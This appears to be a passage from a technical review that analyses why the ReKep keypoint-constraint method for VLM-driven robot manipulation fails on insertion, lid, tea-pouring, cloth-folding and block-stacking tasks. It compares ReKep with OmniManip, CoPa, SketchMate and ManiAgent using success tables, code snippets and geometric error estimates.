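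The same 4 cm error would change the angle by 8 degrees if the points were 30 cm apart and by 27 degrees if they were 8 cm apart. An error along the line between the points would not change the angle. Small objects are therefore affected most, and merging also leaves them with the fewest keypoint candidates.

Camera feedback does not correct a point that started in the wrong place, because even a perfect tracker would follow the wrong spot for the whole task. If the tracker only loses the handle briefly, the angle can recover once the handle comes back into view.

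### The lid, the pan and the dustpan

Patel and colleagues show ReKep's candidate keypoints for the other tasks but publish no programs for them. In the lid image, no candidate appears on the handle. The task is easy to state as constraints: the gripper must grasp the handle, and then a point on the lid must rise 15 cm above a point on the pot's rim. The missing handle point is therefore an error in choosing keypoints, since the constraint language can express the task.

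The VLM had few ways around this problem. If the handle is a knob in the middle of the lid, the average of several points around the edge would be close to it, but the prompt's rule of one keypoint per grasp discourages averaging for grasps, the one place this task needs it. The grasp detector might also have helped, if the proposed grasp nearest to a point on the lid was on the knob. The released code has no detector, so the gripper would go to the chosen point itself, where a smooth lid has nothing to hold. Patel and colleagues do not say which method they used for ReKep's grasps.

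It is not certain why the handle had no candidate, but candidate merging is one plausible cause. If the clustering step put one candidate on the handle and another on the lid 4 cm away, ReKep would keep only one of them under the merging distance in either the paper or the code, and the one it kept might not be on the handle. The clustering step may equally have produced no candidate there, for example because the handle looked much like the rest of the lid. Running the proposal step on the same image without merging would distinguish the two explanations, but Patel and colleagues do not report such a test.

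For *ZeroMimic* (2025), a system that learns skills from web videos, another team ran the released ReKep code on a real Franka arm as a baseline and adjusted its keypoint proposal step. They modified both clustering algorithms to give the VLM cleaner points and discarded masks that were too large or too small. A person also steered the gripper through the grasps so that failed grasps would not count against ReKep. Patel and colleagues mention no comparable changes, so their 50 per cent may partly reflect a proposal step that nobody had adjusted for their camera and objects.

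In the spatula task, Patel and colleagues found that the candidate keypoints clustered around the corners of the pan. These points cannot have been tightly bunched unless the team had altered the merging step, which thins out points that are close together. More likely, there were points at the corners but none in the middle, where the spatula's head should go.

This gap is easier to repair than the missing handle. The average of two opposite corners is the middle of the pan, and the prompt allows averages in a placing stage. If the VLM had opposite corners and aimed at one of them, the error was in the constraint it wrote. If it had only two neighbouring corners, their average would lie on the pan's edge, and the candidate points would be mainly at fault. The paper does not include the program that would show which happened.

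Tracking is a third possible cause of failure in this task. Patel and colleagues point out that a spatula is hard to track without a 3D model because it is thin and often partly hidden while the robot moves it. A correct program could therefore fail if the tracker lost the spatula's head.

For sweeping, the keypoint candidates were generally well placed and the executions succeeded, even though ReKep's solver treats everything outside the gripper as still and so cannot predict that a brush will push trash. The program can work without that prediction if it moves the brush from behind the trash towards the dustpan, since this pushes the trash along. If every sweeping run succeeded, ReKep did better on this task than RIGVid, which succeeded in 70 per cent of runs, but averaged only 33 per cent on the other three tasks, compared with 90 per cent for RIGVid.

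The contrast between sweeping and the other tasks is only weak evidence that keypoints decided the outcome, because the tasks differ in other ways too. For instance, sweeping does not require holding a container at a particular angle. Combining hand-marked keypoints with functions written by the VLM would have tested the explanation directly, but neither this test nor the tea trials included that condition.

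### A baseline run by competitors

Unfamiliarity with ReKep probably doesn't explain its low score, even though teams usually know their own system better than the one they compare it with. The two teams overlapped. Yunzhu Li is an author of both papers, and Patel, Huang and Li had worked together on another method in which a VLM writes rewards over keypoints. However, teams also usually have more reason to tune their own system, and the lack of detail about ReKep's tracker, grasps and trial numbers remains a problem.

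RIGVid has since become a baseline itself. *GenVid2Robot* (2026), which also turns generated videos into robot motion, reports higher success rates than "ReKep-style" and "RIGVid-style" variants. This comparison also comes from a competitor, whose team tested its own reproductions of the two systems.

Patel and colleagues suggest that constraints written by a VLM may be too compact to contain the detail a robot needs. The failures they describe do not establish this. The lid needed a point on its handle rather than a richer kind of instruction, and the watering can needed two terms swapped. A task that still failed with hand-marked points and hand-written functions would be stronger evidence, but they did not run that test.

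But they say the result does not rule out other or later VLM-based methods closing the gap. How much a better VLM would help depends on the fault. It might well give the upright constraint the right sign, or average the corners of the pan. For the lid, it would have to estimate the handle's position from other points, or somebody would have to change how ReKep proposes candidate keypoints.

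## Inserting a pen, a flower and a teapot lid: points that are hidden or lie in empty space

ReKep missed the handle of the pot lid, but a keypoint candidate could have landed there because the handle is solid. To put a flower in a vase, however, a robot has to aim at the middle of the vase's mouth, which is empty space. ReKep takes its candidates from visible surfaces, so it cannot propose that point. The program has to compute it from other points, such as those on the rim.

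In *OmniManip*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested ReKep on three tasks of this kind: putting a flower in a vase, a pen in a holder and a lid on a teapot. ReKep succeeded in 8 of 30 trials, and the team's own system, also called OmniManip, succeeded in 18.

### Six tasks with rigid objects

Pan and colleagues mounted one depth camera on the gripper of a Franka arm and placed another opposite the robot. They ran every system ten times on each task and rearranged the objects after every trial. OmniManip used GPT-4o as its VLM. They compared it with VoxPoser, the version of ReKep in which the VLM writes the program, and *CoPa* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which describes parts of objects as lines and surfaces instead of points.

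The table gives successes out of ten for the six tasks with rigid objects. The last two columns show OmniManip, first without and then with a step in which the VLM checks the plan before the arm moves.

| Task | VoxPoser | CoPa | ReKep | OmniManip, no check | OmniManip, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour tea | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Insert flower into vase | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Insert pen in holder | 0 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
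| Fit lid onto teapot | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Recycle battery | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Pick up cup on dish | 3 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 15.0% | 30.0% | 45.0% | 51.7% | 68.3% |

ReKep and the full OmniManip system each succeeded in 16 of 20 trials on the battery and the cup. The difference in their overall success comes entirely from the tea and the three insertions. ReKep succeeded in 3 of 10 tea trials, which matches what Huang and colleagues found on their own robot.

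Empty space alone may not explain the low insertion scores. The three tasks also require the robot to hold an object at a particular angle, and so does pouring tea, on which ReKep did no better. Picking up a cup requires neither a point in empty space nor a particular angle. The openings probably also differed in width, but Pan and colleagues do not give their sizes.

### The same task from five camera angles

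A better test of the empty-space explanation is to keep the task the same and move the camera. Pan and colleagues did this with battery recycling, moving the camera from a front view (0 degrees) to an overhead view (90 degrees).

| Successes out of ten | 0° | 25° | 45° | 75° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReKep | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| OmniManip | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

ReKep found suitable points from above, but from the front the ideal target is in empty space, where no candidate point can lie. A horizontal opening of width w appears only w · sin α tall to a camera looking down at angle α, so a 10 cm opening appears about 4 cm tall at 25 degrees and as a line at 0. If the angle made no difference, a split as uneven as 0 and 7 would occur about 0.3 per cent of the time. But the angle also affects segmentation and depth measurement, so the missing target may not explain the whole drop in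 performance.

With the camera straight above, ReKep's score on the battery task is the same as in the main table, so the main test may well have used a high camera angle for that task.

Direct evidence on candidate quality is more limited. Pan and colleagues show a tea-pouring scene and argue that ReKep's clustering ignores the task and so struggles to produce enough relevant points. They also find that CoPa's segmentation is sensitive to texture and part shape. They do not count how often either problem occurred.

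Two other teams report similar trouble with ReKep. *O$^3$Afford* (2025) presents a system that learns from one example how two objects should interact. The team also tested ReKep on five tasks, with ten trials each. ReKep succeeded two to five times per task and did worse as the team removed camera views. In the *ZeroMimic* tests, ReKep failed to put a bag of pasta in a drawer because its vision module had trouble placing a reliable keypoint inside the empty drawer. The floor of a drawer is a surface, unlike the middle of a vase's mouth, but it may have too few features for the clustering step to single out.

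### Finding the middle of an opening from its rim

A function can still refer to the centre of a round opening if it has enough points on the rim. It can average two opposite points or compute the centre of the circle through any three.

The prompt suggests averaging several points, which gives the centre of an opening only if the points are spread evenly around it. Suppose a vase has a mouth 8 cm across and three candidate keypoints on the near side of its rim, 60 degrees apart. Their average is 2.7 cm from the centre, two thirds of the way to the rim. Fitting a circle through the three points gives the right centre, but an error of 2 mm in the middle point shifts that centre by about 4 mm.

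ReKep's merging step can also remove rim points. If it keeps no two candidates closer than 8 cm, a mouth must be at least 9.2 cm across to hold three rim points and 8 cm across to hold two. With the 6 cm merging distance in the released code, the minimums are 6.9 cm and 6 cm. Many vases and small teapots have narrower openings. Their missing rim points are a keypoint error, because a finer merging step could supply them and the VLM could then write the target in the constraint language. The VLM can also add an offset to one rim point, but then it has to guess the radius in metres and the direction in the robot's coordinates.

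In the pen-in-holder program that Huang and colleagues released with their code, the VLM took the mean of points 3, 4, 5 and 6 as the centre of the holder's opening. According to the stored coordinates, points 4 and 5 are 7 to 12 cm lower than the other two, so probably only points 3 and 6 are on the rim. The mean is about 5 cm too low and 2 cm to the side of the holder's listed position. Averaging only points 3 and 6 would give the right height and reduce the sideways error to 0.8 cm. The mistake does little harm here because the holder is more than 13 cm wide, but in a vase with a 5 cm mouth, the same sideways error would bring the stem close to the rim.

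The same program requires the pen to be upright, using this function:

```python
pen_vector = keypoints[1] - keypoints[0]
z_axis = np.array([0, 0, 1])
cost = np.linalg.norm(np.cross(pen_vector, z_axis))
```

The cost is zero whenever the pen is vertical, whichever end is up. That may not matter for a pen, but a flower entering the vase head first would also satisfy the formula. The prompt's bouquet example describes "upright" as parallel to the z-axis, which also allows an upside-down bouquet. A dot product would distinguish the two directions, so using this formula for a flower would be a constraint-writing error. In practice, the flower may stay the right way up because the solver favors nearby poses. Pan and colleagues do not publish ReKep's flower programs, so readers cannot check whether any of the eight failures happened this way.

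### Rims and stems in CoPa

CoPa can reach the middle of an opening without separate rim points. Its VLM first selects the relevant parts, such as the stem of the flower and the rim of the vase. The system represents slender parts as arrows and other parts as surfaces, each with a centre and a perpendicular direction. If it segments the whole rim, the centre of that surface should lie in the middle of the mouth. The VLM then describes how these elements should relate, such as two arrows being collinear, and a solver finds a gripper pose. After that, the VLM can add simple movements, such as lowering the object by 7 cm.

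Huang, Lin and colleagues tested CoPa with GPT-4V on ten tasks, each with ten variations of the scene. It succeeded in 63 per cent of trials overall, including 7 of 10 with the flower and 6 of 10 when putting a spoon into a cup. When the VLM had to specify the gripper's poses as numbers instead of relations, successes fell to 0 of 10 with the flower and 3 of 10 with the spoon. Having the VLM specify relations and a solver calculate the numbers therefore seems to help with insertion, as it does in ReKep.

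In Pan and colleagues' tests, CoPa inserted the flower in 4 of 10 trials and the pen in 4 of 10, while ReKep inserted the flower in 2 and the pen in 3. This fits the idea that a rim's centre is useful, but chance could easily explain the difference between 8 and 5 successes in 20 trials each. Chance could also explain CoPa's drop from 7 successes to 4 with the flower, as could different objects and cameras.

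### Points that move with the whole object

OmniManip gives each object its own coordinate frame and stores points and directions in that frame. If a vase is 20 cm tall and its frame starts at the centre of the base, the centre of its mouth is always at p = (0, 0, 20 cm). The position in the room is

x = R · p + t

where R is the vase's current rotation and t the position of its base. The point p does not have to lie on a surface.

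OmniManip generates a complete 3D model of each object from one view, and a pose-estimation model estimates the object's rotation R and translation t. The VLM locates visible points, such as a teapot's handle, on an image overlaid with a grid. For "invisible or intangible" points, such as the centre of the teapot's opening, it uses a view of the 3D model, and switches to a second view at right angles if the first is ambiguous.

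Directions come from the object's principal axes. The VLM describes what each axis means, and a language model scores how relevant that axis is to the task. A constraint then sets a distance between two points and an angle between two directions. For the pen, the long axis must line up with the holder.

Pan and colleagues compared these axes with directions sampled evenly from all possible rotations. The principal axes raised the success rate from 50 to 80 per cent on the battery task and from 30 to 70 per cent on the tea task. They did not run this comparison on an insertion task.

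During the movement, OmniManip tracks the pose of the whole object, so it can still locate the vase's mouth when the flower covers it. Tracking separate surface points is less reliable. Patel and colleagues found that every point-tracking method they tried failed under extreme rotations, because points visible at first turned out of the camera's view. Standing up a pen that lies on a table takes a quarter-turn, which may hide tracked points in the same way.

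The approach depends on the quality of the generated 3D model, in which the shape of any surface hidden from the camera is a guess. Those surfaces may include the inside of the holder. The approach also doesn't work for deformable objects.

### Checking a picture of the result

Before the arm moves, OmniManip renders an image of the two objects in the planned arrangement and prompts the VLM to judge it. If the VLM rejects the arrangement, the system tries the next constraint on its list. If the VLM calls for refinement, the system tries six directions close to the chosen one. It refines only once per stage, and if no option passes, it reports failure.

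The check raised the score from 4 to 6 for the flower, from 5 to 7 for the pen and from 3 to 5 for the lid. Total successes rose from 12 to 18 in 30 trials. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 20 per cent of the time, but the score rose on all six rigid-object tasks, so the check probably helps.

Because the check happens before the arm moves, it can only correct errors in the plan. If the measured gain is accurate, at least a third of the 18 insertion failures without the check came from plans that were already wrong. In the 12 failures that remained with the check, the VLM may have approved a bad plan, particularly if the 3D model was wrong, because the picture would then contain the same mistake. The pen may also have shifted in the gripper. The arm itself could do the task, since a neural network that Pan and colleagues trained on 150 runs recorded with OmniManip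 inserted the pen 86 per cent of the time.

OmniManip without the check succeeded 12 times and ReKep 8 times, and chance would produce a gap that large about 40 per cent of the time. The study is therefore only weak evidence that coordinates fixed to the object are enough to improve insertion.

ReKep could use a similar check. The code that Huang and colleagues released can already draw the gripper at its planned pose within the scanned scene, but it shows this picture to a person and never sends it to the VLM.

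### How much error a pen holder allows

A pen holder with assumed dimensions shows how accurate the points have to be. If the holder's mouth is 9 cm across and the pen is 1 cm thick, the tip can be up to 4 cm from the centre. Suppose also that the camera cannot see the tip, but the pen has two keypoints 10 cm apart, the lower one 3 cm above the tip.

```python
# assumed keypoints: 0 = near the top of the pen, 1 = 10 cm further down,
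# 2 and 3 = opposite points on the rim of the holder
def tip_over_opening(end_effector, keypoints):
    tip = keypoints[1] + 0.3 * (keypoints[1] - keypoints[0])
    centre = (keypoints[2] + keypoints[3]) / 2
    return np.linalg.norm((tip - centre)[:2]) - 0.04
```

The function needs no keypoint at the tip or in the middle of the opening, but it scores every position within 4 cm of the centre equally. The solver may therefore choose a position at the limit, where the slightest error makes the pen hit the rim.

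If each keypoint is off by 1 cm, the computed tip can be off by 1.6 cm and the centre by 1 cm, for a combined error of 2.6 cm. A careful programmer would therefore replace 0.04 with 0.014. Even that is not enough in the worst case, because the released code treats the gripper as having arrived once it is within 3 cm and 3 degrees of its target. A pen aimed exactly at the centre could end up 5.6 cm away, not counting tilt. Errors will often partly cancel, so many trials would still succeed.

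Now suppose the pen has to go into a desk stand with a hole 1.2 cm wide, which leaves 1 mm on each side. The VLM can state this requirement in the constraint language by writing 0.001 instead of 0.04. But the merging step would leave at most one candidate on such a small rim, which is a keypoint error. Even if a person marked the points by hand, the tracker would cause a miss, because it recognises each point by image features averaged over everything within 2 cm, an area larger than the hole. This would be an execution failure.

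### Plugs and pegs with a fraction of a millimetre to spare

In *SketchMate*, Wang (2026) ran ReKep on 69 simulated insertions of parts such as plugs and pegs. Such parts typically have clearances of 0.1 to 0.3 mm. ReKep completed none of the insertions, and neither did MOKA, a system in which the VLM selects marks and tiles in an image. Wang's own system, SketchMate, completed 61. All three systems used the same VLM, planner and controller, so a weaker model or arm cannot explain the failures. This is again a developer's test of competing systems, but one would expect ReKep's keypoints to miss by several millimetres.

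In SketchMate, the VLM selects what to measure and geometric software measures it. For example, the VLM points at a hole, and a tool fits a circle to the 3D points on the hole's rim. After the grasp, the robot holds the part over an upward-facing camera and views the socket through a camera on its wrist, at 0.16 mm per pixel. It then searches for the position and rotation at which the part fits the socket. The close-up views also correct a plug's orientation when the VLM has misread it. If the part catches at the entrance, the controller moves it in a small spiral until it drops in.

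For each part, SketchMate computes a centre point, an insertion axis and a direction that fixes the rotation, plus a depth for the hole. Three accurately placed points per part would define the centre and both directions, and ordinary constraint functions could require them to line up. Wang's result therefore mainly reflects how coarsely ReKep places and measures its points. The spiral search, however, depends on whether the part has caught and where the robot has already tried, information that a function of the current keypoint positions does not receive.

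### A narrow neck that no camera can see

A language limit arises when no camera can see the space that matters. Suppose two opaque vases look identical from outside, but one narrows below the rim to less than the width of the stem. If no camera can see down the neck, the same-points test applies, because the visible points match although the stem fits only one of the vases. Wang notes that the bottom of a narrow opening is often out of view of every camera. If a camera above the vase could see the narrow part, the language could refer to it, and the missing point would be a keypoint error instead.

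The teapot lid's underside faces the table in the first image, so ReKep gets no candidates there. By the same reasoning, that alone is not a language limit, because a camera could see the underside once the robot lifts the lid. If the lid is round and has a knob in the middle, the program doesn't need those points. It can place the knob over the centre of the pot's opening and use two more points on top of the lid to keep it level.

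## Folding clothes: aligned corners and unstated flatness

To fold a towel in half, a program places the two far corners on the two near ones. Huang and colleagues tested ReKep on two folding tasks with their two-arm robot.

In the first task, the operator laid a sweater flat, with small deformations at the sleeves, neck and bottom. The robot typically had to grasp both sleeves, fold them to the middle, grasp the neck and bring it to the bottom. Any sequence of folds passed if the sweater ended up covering at most half its original area. In the second task, a person held two corners of a large blanket. The robot had to grasp the two opposite corners and bring them to the person's hands, left to left and right to right.

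| Successes out of ten | VoxPoser | Generated program | Human-written program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold sweater | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Fold blanket with a person | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Fold blanket, with a disturbance | 0 | 3 | 5 |

If the two kinds of program were equally good, a gap as large as the blanket's would occur by chance 37 per cent of the time, or 65 per cent with a disturbance. The human-written programs also failed in 4 of 10 sweater trials, so most of the sweater failures might have happened even if the VLM had made no mistakes.

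### Eight kinds of garment

In a further test, GPT-4o wrote ten programs for each of eight kinds of garment. Before the arms moved, a person judged whether each program was feasible, meaning that the arms would not cross and collide and that the folds could reduce the garment to half its area. The robot then carried out only the feasible programs, again in ten trials per garment. Huang and colleagues give the rates in the first version of their paper.

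| Garment | Feasible programs out of ten | Successful executions out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sweater | 6 | 6 |
| Shirt | 4 | 5 |
| Hoodie | 4 | 6 |
| Vest | 6 | 9 |
| Dress | 3 | 7 |
| Pants | 7 | 8 |
| Shorts | 7 | 9 |
| Scarf | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 52.5% | 73.8% |

Multiplying the two rates for each garment suggests the whole system would succeed about 40 per cent of the time. For the sweater the product is 36 per cent, which is compatible with the 5 successes in 10 attempts in the main trials.

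Of the 80 programs, 38 were unusable before the robot moved, while only 21 of the 80 executions failed. In the error analysis of the main trials, the tracker caused the most failures, but it could not have caused any here because the team had switched it off. The feasibility score doesn't separate keypoint errors from constraint-writing errors, because a program fails the check whether the sleeve had no keypoint candidate or the VLM wrote a bad constraint function for it.

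Execution succeeded less often for the sweater, shirt and hoodie (17 of 30) than for the other garments (42 of 50). This may be because sleeves require extra folds, and each fold starts from the shape left by the previous one. GPT-4o's programs for these three garments were no better than average, although the prompt describes in words how to fold sleeves and a jacket.

### Missing folds and crossed arms

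Huang and colleagues report that the VLM sometimes left out steps the operator expected. They add that folding is open-ended and often depends on personal preference.

Omitting a fold is an error only if the task requires that fold. If a program folds the sleeves in and then stops, the sweater probably still covers more than half its original area, so the program has left out a fold that the criterion requires. This is a constraint-writing error, provided that the neck and bottom had keypoint candidates. If the program instead brings the neck to the bottom but never folds the sleeves in, the sweater covers about half its original area, with the sleeves sticking out, and may well pass. The instruction didn't ask for the sleeves to be folded in, but a user who wants that can add it.

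The published prompt may have encouraged omissions. Its jacket example is labeled as having three stages but lists four: grasp the sleeves, fold them in, grasp the neck, and align it with the bottom. A model that kept to three would have to drop a stage or merge two. There is no evidence of how often GPT-4o did either.

Better keypoint labels might also help. In *CLASP* (2025), a VLM uses semantic keypoints, which identify parts of a garment such as sleeves, to plan how to handle clothes. Without these keypoints, the VLM often hallucinated or produced wrong plans, especially for long folding tasks. Human experts marked the keypoints for this test, so it shows that good keypoints help but not whether a system can find them.

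A two-arm robot also has to decide which hand goes where. In ReKep, each arm has its own constraint functions, and the VLM assigns the corners by choosing keypoint numbers. Huang and colleagues say this takes spatial knowledge. The VLM has to know that the bottom of a shirt often needs a hand at each corner, and that a blanket's bottom-left corner belongs on the top-left one, since another pairing may make the arms collide.

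Crossing the pairs of corners is a keypoint error, because the functions have the right form but refer to the wrong points. If both corners have candidate keypoints but the program uses one hand for a fold that needs two, the error is in writing the constraints, because the program lacks a function for the second hand.

Simple geometry could catch crossed pairs before the arms move. On a towel 40 cm wide and 60 cm long, two corners that travel straight to the opposite end cover a total of 120 cm. If they swap sides, each travels along a 72 cm diagonal, and the total rises to 144 cm. The crossed pairing is always longer for the corners of a flat rectangle, so a short routine could compare the totals and swap the keypoint numbers if needed. This check would not detect whether the VLM had picked the wrong four points.

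### What the team switched off for cloth

Huang and colleagues ran the folding tasks without several parts of ReKep. The prompt discourages path constraints for cloth, and without them the robot does not go back for a sleeve that slips out of the gripper.

They also disabled collision checking for all tasks with deformable objects. They give no reason, but folding requires laying cloth on cloth, and ReKep normally penalises the gripper and whatever it holds for coming within 15 cm of other surfaces. It is unclear whether they also disabled the separate penalty that keeps the two arms apart. If they did, the solver would not have penalised a collision between the arms when the VLM crossed the corners.

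For the execution part of the garment test, the researchers turned off the point tracker as well, because its estimates became unstable when the robot folded a garment many times. They do not explain how the robot located the keypoints after the first fold. If it relied on the first image and the fold had dragged the sweater 3 cm across the table, the gripper would have reached for the neck 3 cm from its true position. That miss would be an execution failure, since the program could be correct.

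This is the only folding test for which the paper mentions turning off the tracker, so the tracker was presumably on in the main sweater trials. Human-written programs succeeded in 6 of 10 of those trials, and feasible generated programs succeeded in 6 of 10 without the tracker. These small samples show no sign that tracking helped with the sweater.

### Why a rigid sweater cannot fold

ReKep's solver assumes that all keypoints on the grasped object or part move rigidly with the gripper, and it relies on segmentation masks to group the keypoints.

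This works for a teapot, but suppose that a whole sweater forms one mask, and that a function measures the distance from the end of a sleeve, a, to the middle of the chest, b. If the gripper's movement applies the rigid motion T to both points, the predicted distance is

‖T(a) − T(b)‖ = ‖a − b‖

because rigid motions preserve distances. The function then has the same value for every gripper pose, and the solver cannot find a pose that brings the sleeve closer to the chest.

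The robot did fold sweaters, so the team must have avoided this case. Their paper does not explain how, but the segmentation model may have given each sleeve its own mask, or the team may have let only the pinched point move with the gripper.

If the solver's prediction moves only the pinched point, it is accurate where accuracy matters most to the program, because the cloth between the fingers moves with them. It is wrong about the rest of the garment, which it keeps still. As the gripper carries a sleeve inwards, the fabric behind it drapes and the shoulder partly follows.

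Normally the tracker soon corrects such errors by supplying new positions, but the garment executions ran without it.

### Aligned corners on a bunched towel

Suppose the robot places the far corners of the 60 cm towel exactly on the near ones. A neat fold puts the crease 30 cm from the corners. If the towel bunches up, the crease may be only 20 cm away, with the extra 10 cm of each layer standing up in ridges. The four corners are in the same places either way, so by the same-points test, no function of the corner positions alone can require the towel to be flat.

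Huang and colleagues report that the constraints in the generated garment programs almost always brought two keypoints together. They mention no constraint on the cloth in between, so a fold could apparently satisfy the program even if the cloth wasn't flat.

The success criterion doesn't require flatness either. The bunched towel covers 33 per cent of its original area, so it passes the half-area rule more easily than the neat one. A crumpled heap could pass too. A flat single fold can only just reach the limit. If the edges miss each other by a distance δ on a towel of length L, the folded towel covers

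1/2 + δ/(2L)

of its original area. A miss of 1 cm on the 60 cm towel gives 50.8 per cent, which fails if the operator applies the rule strictly. Sweaters have more room for error because the robot folds the sleeves in first, but a scarf or a pair of shorts may need only one fold. In practice the operator probably ignored a centimetre. The paper does not mention bunching, and the criterion would not have counted it as a failure.

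### Would more keypoints help?

The constraint language can, in principle, require a simple towel fold to be flat. Two extra keypoints are enough, placed halfway along the long sides, where the ends of the crease should be.

```python
# assumed keypoints: 0 and 1 = near corners, 2 and 3 = far corners,
# 4 and 5 = halfway along the two long sides
def crease_pulled_out(end_effector, keypoints):
    left = np.linalg.norm(keypoints[4] - keypoints[0])
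    right = np.linalg.norm(keypoints[5] - keypoints[1])
    return 0.29 - min(left, right)
```

If the cloth doesn't stretch and a midpoint is a full 30 cm from its corner, the cloth along that edge has no slack to form a ridge. Once all the edges are straight, the rest of the towel must also be flat. The function above allows 1 cm of slack and returns at least 0.09 for the bunched towel, so it detects the problem.

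If a program lacks such a function, the cause is a constraint-writing error if the six points were available, and a keypoint error otherwise. A keypoint error is more likely with ReKep, because it proposes at most five candidate keypoints for a towel that forms a single mask, and these may lie well inside the corners.

The function also needs the towel's length, which the VLM has to estimate because it receives no coordinates. A bigger difficulty is that a small error in distance can hide a tall ridge. If two points are a length s apart along the cloth and the program tolerates a shortfall ε, the tallest ridge that fits between them is

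h = ½ · √(s² − (s − ε)²)

With a 30 cm span of cloth (s) and a 1 cm tolerance (ε), the ridge can be 3.8 cm high. Limiting the ridge to 1 cm would require a tolerance of about 0.7 mm, and ReKep's tracker is unlikely to be that accurate.

Placing the points closer together has limited benefit. Even with points every 8 cm, about the closest spacing the paper's merging step allows, a 1 cm tolerance permits a ridge of 1.9 cm. Covering the towel at this spacing takes about 48 points, and the system has to track all of them.

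Folding also hides most of these points. When a towel is folded in half, its upper face turns inward, so the points marked there end up between the layers. The face now on top was against the table in the first image, so it has no keypoints. On plain cloth, many points look alike, and the tracker may confuse one corner with another.

Other systems have had similar trouble. *Instant-Fold* (2026), which learns to fold from a human demonstration, lists the robot blocking the overhead camera during second folds as a common cause of failure. *BiFold* (2025), which folds with two hands from language instructions, criticises an earlier method for using only 200 points, too few to cover the relevant parts of a garment. This is a competitor's judgement, and the earlier method used its points to choose where to pick up the cloth, but 200 is still four times the number of points in the towel grid above.

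A new image after each fold could supply updated keypoints, but it may not show what the robot should do next. Barbany, Colomé and Torras (2025) argue in *Beyond Static Perception* that hidden layers and accumulated errors can make a garment's state ambiguous in a single image. They also give their folding model earlier images.

Some facts about hidden layers meet the definition of a language limit. For example, once the body of a sweater covers both sleeves, there may be no visible point that shows which sleeve is on top. The program can still control which sleeve is on top by folding the other one in an earlier stage.

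### Stricter definitions of a fold

Cloth-folding studies differ in whether they test for flatness. *Enabling Robust Cloth Manipulation via Inference-Time Simulator-in-the-Loop Refinement* (2026) reconstructs the whole surface of the cloth from images, but counts a real fold as successful if the corners in every target pair are within 2 cm of each other, so a bunched towel with aligned corners would pass. *DeformGen* (2026) checks how well the outline of a folded cloth fits a triangle, which would not detect a ridge in the middle. *UMI-Bench 1.0* (2026) requires folded pants to be compact, stable and visually regular, which is closer to what a person would want but harder to write as a function.

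*Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test in simulation, in which a folded towel must meet four conditions at once. A keypoint program could state some of these conditions more easily than others.

| Condition | What a keypoint program would need |
|---|---|
| Matching corners within 5 cm | One distance per pair, as in ReKep's folding programs |
| Moved layer at least 3 mm above the target corners | A difference in height, probably smaller than the tracking error |
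| Footprint of 42 to 58 per cent of the original area | Points at the ends of the crease, and the towel's original size |
| Thickness below 5 cm | Points across the upper surface, which faced the table in the first image |

The team tested language models that control a robot by writing code that calls perception and movement tools, without keypoint constraints. One such agent folded no towels in ten simulated trials when it used GPT-6 Astra Pro, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Fable 5.1, and it folded one when it used Gemini 3.8 Flash. The team's own system, RPG, folded three after 15 rounds of practice in which it revised its code. RPG failed 11 of 220 trials across 22 tasks, and 7 of those failures were in towel folding.

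On a real robot, the agent with GPT-6 Astra Pro folded 9 of 10 towels and RPG folded all ten. Here a towel passed if it covered 40 to 60 per cent of its original area and had roughly parallel sides, with no limit on thickness. This looser criterion probably explains part of the improvement over simulation, but the cloth was also real, and Wang and colleagues warn that the two tests may differ in difficulty.

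In *SimEX*, Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2026) had Fable 5.1 write code for a robot to fold a real towel in half. The programs it wrote without practice failed in all 10 trials. After the model developed its tools in simulation and refined them over five real trials, the robot succeeded in 8 of 10. The improved version flattened the towel after folding it, which suggests that placing the cloth accurately was not enough for a good fold.

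A ReKep program could flatten a towel by grasping the crease and pulling it outwards, if there were a keypoint on the crease. Smoothing the cloth with an empty gripper is harder to specify, because under the published prompt the VLM can mention the end-effector only in grasping stages, so it can't state where the empty gripper should go.

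## Stacking blocks and laying a breakfast tray: grasp orientation and the order of steps

In a grasping stage, a ReKep program gives the gripper a position to reach but no direction to face. In *ManiAgent*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) name the lack of target grasp poses as one reason ReKep failed to stack blocks in their tests. They attribute other failures to misaligned keypoints and weak planning over many steps. Their own system, also called ManiAgent, did much better on all four tasks they gave both systems.

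ManiAgent uses no constraint functions. One model describes the scene in words, and another chooses the next step. An object detector then finds the objects for that step, and the grasp detector AnyGrasp proposes grasps. A language model combines the coordinates into a series of gripper movements. The system observes the scene again before choosing another step.

### Four tasks and seven models

Yang and colleagues used a small WidowX arm and two depth cameras. The four shared tasks were a simple pick-and-place, stacking blocks, picking an object from a crowded scene after an indirect request, and gathering ingredients for a recipe. They tested each system six times per task with each of seven models, for 168 trials per system.

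| Model | ReKep: pick and place | ReKep: stack blocks | ReKep: crowded scene | ReKep: ingredients | ReKep, total of 24 | ManiAgent, total of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 16 |
| GPT-5-nano | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 17 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 24 |
| Grok 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 22 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
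| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| ReKep, all models (of 42) | 17 | 3 | 12 | 0 | | |
| ManiAgent, all models (of 42) | 38 | 26 | 33 | 27 | | |

Compared model by model, ManiAgent's success rate was higher than ReKep's by 37.5 percentage points (gpt-oss-120b) to 75 points (Claude Sonnet 4). However, GPT-5 wrote ManiAgent's scene descriptions in every row, so only the GPT-5 row, where the difference was 67 points, strictly compares the two systems with the same model. Yang and colleagues also do not explain how they ran ReKep with gpt-oss-120b, which accepts only text, when ReKep depends on a numbered image.

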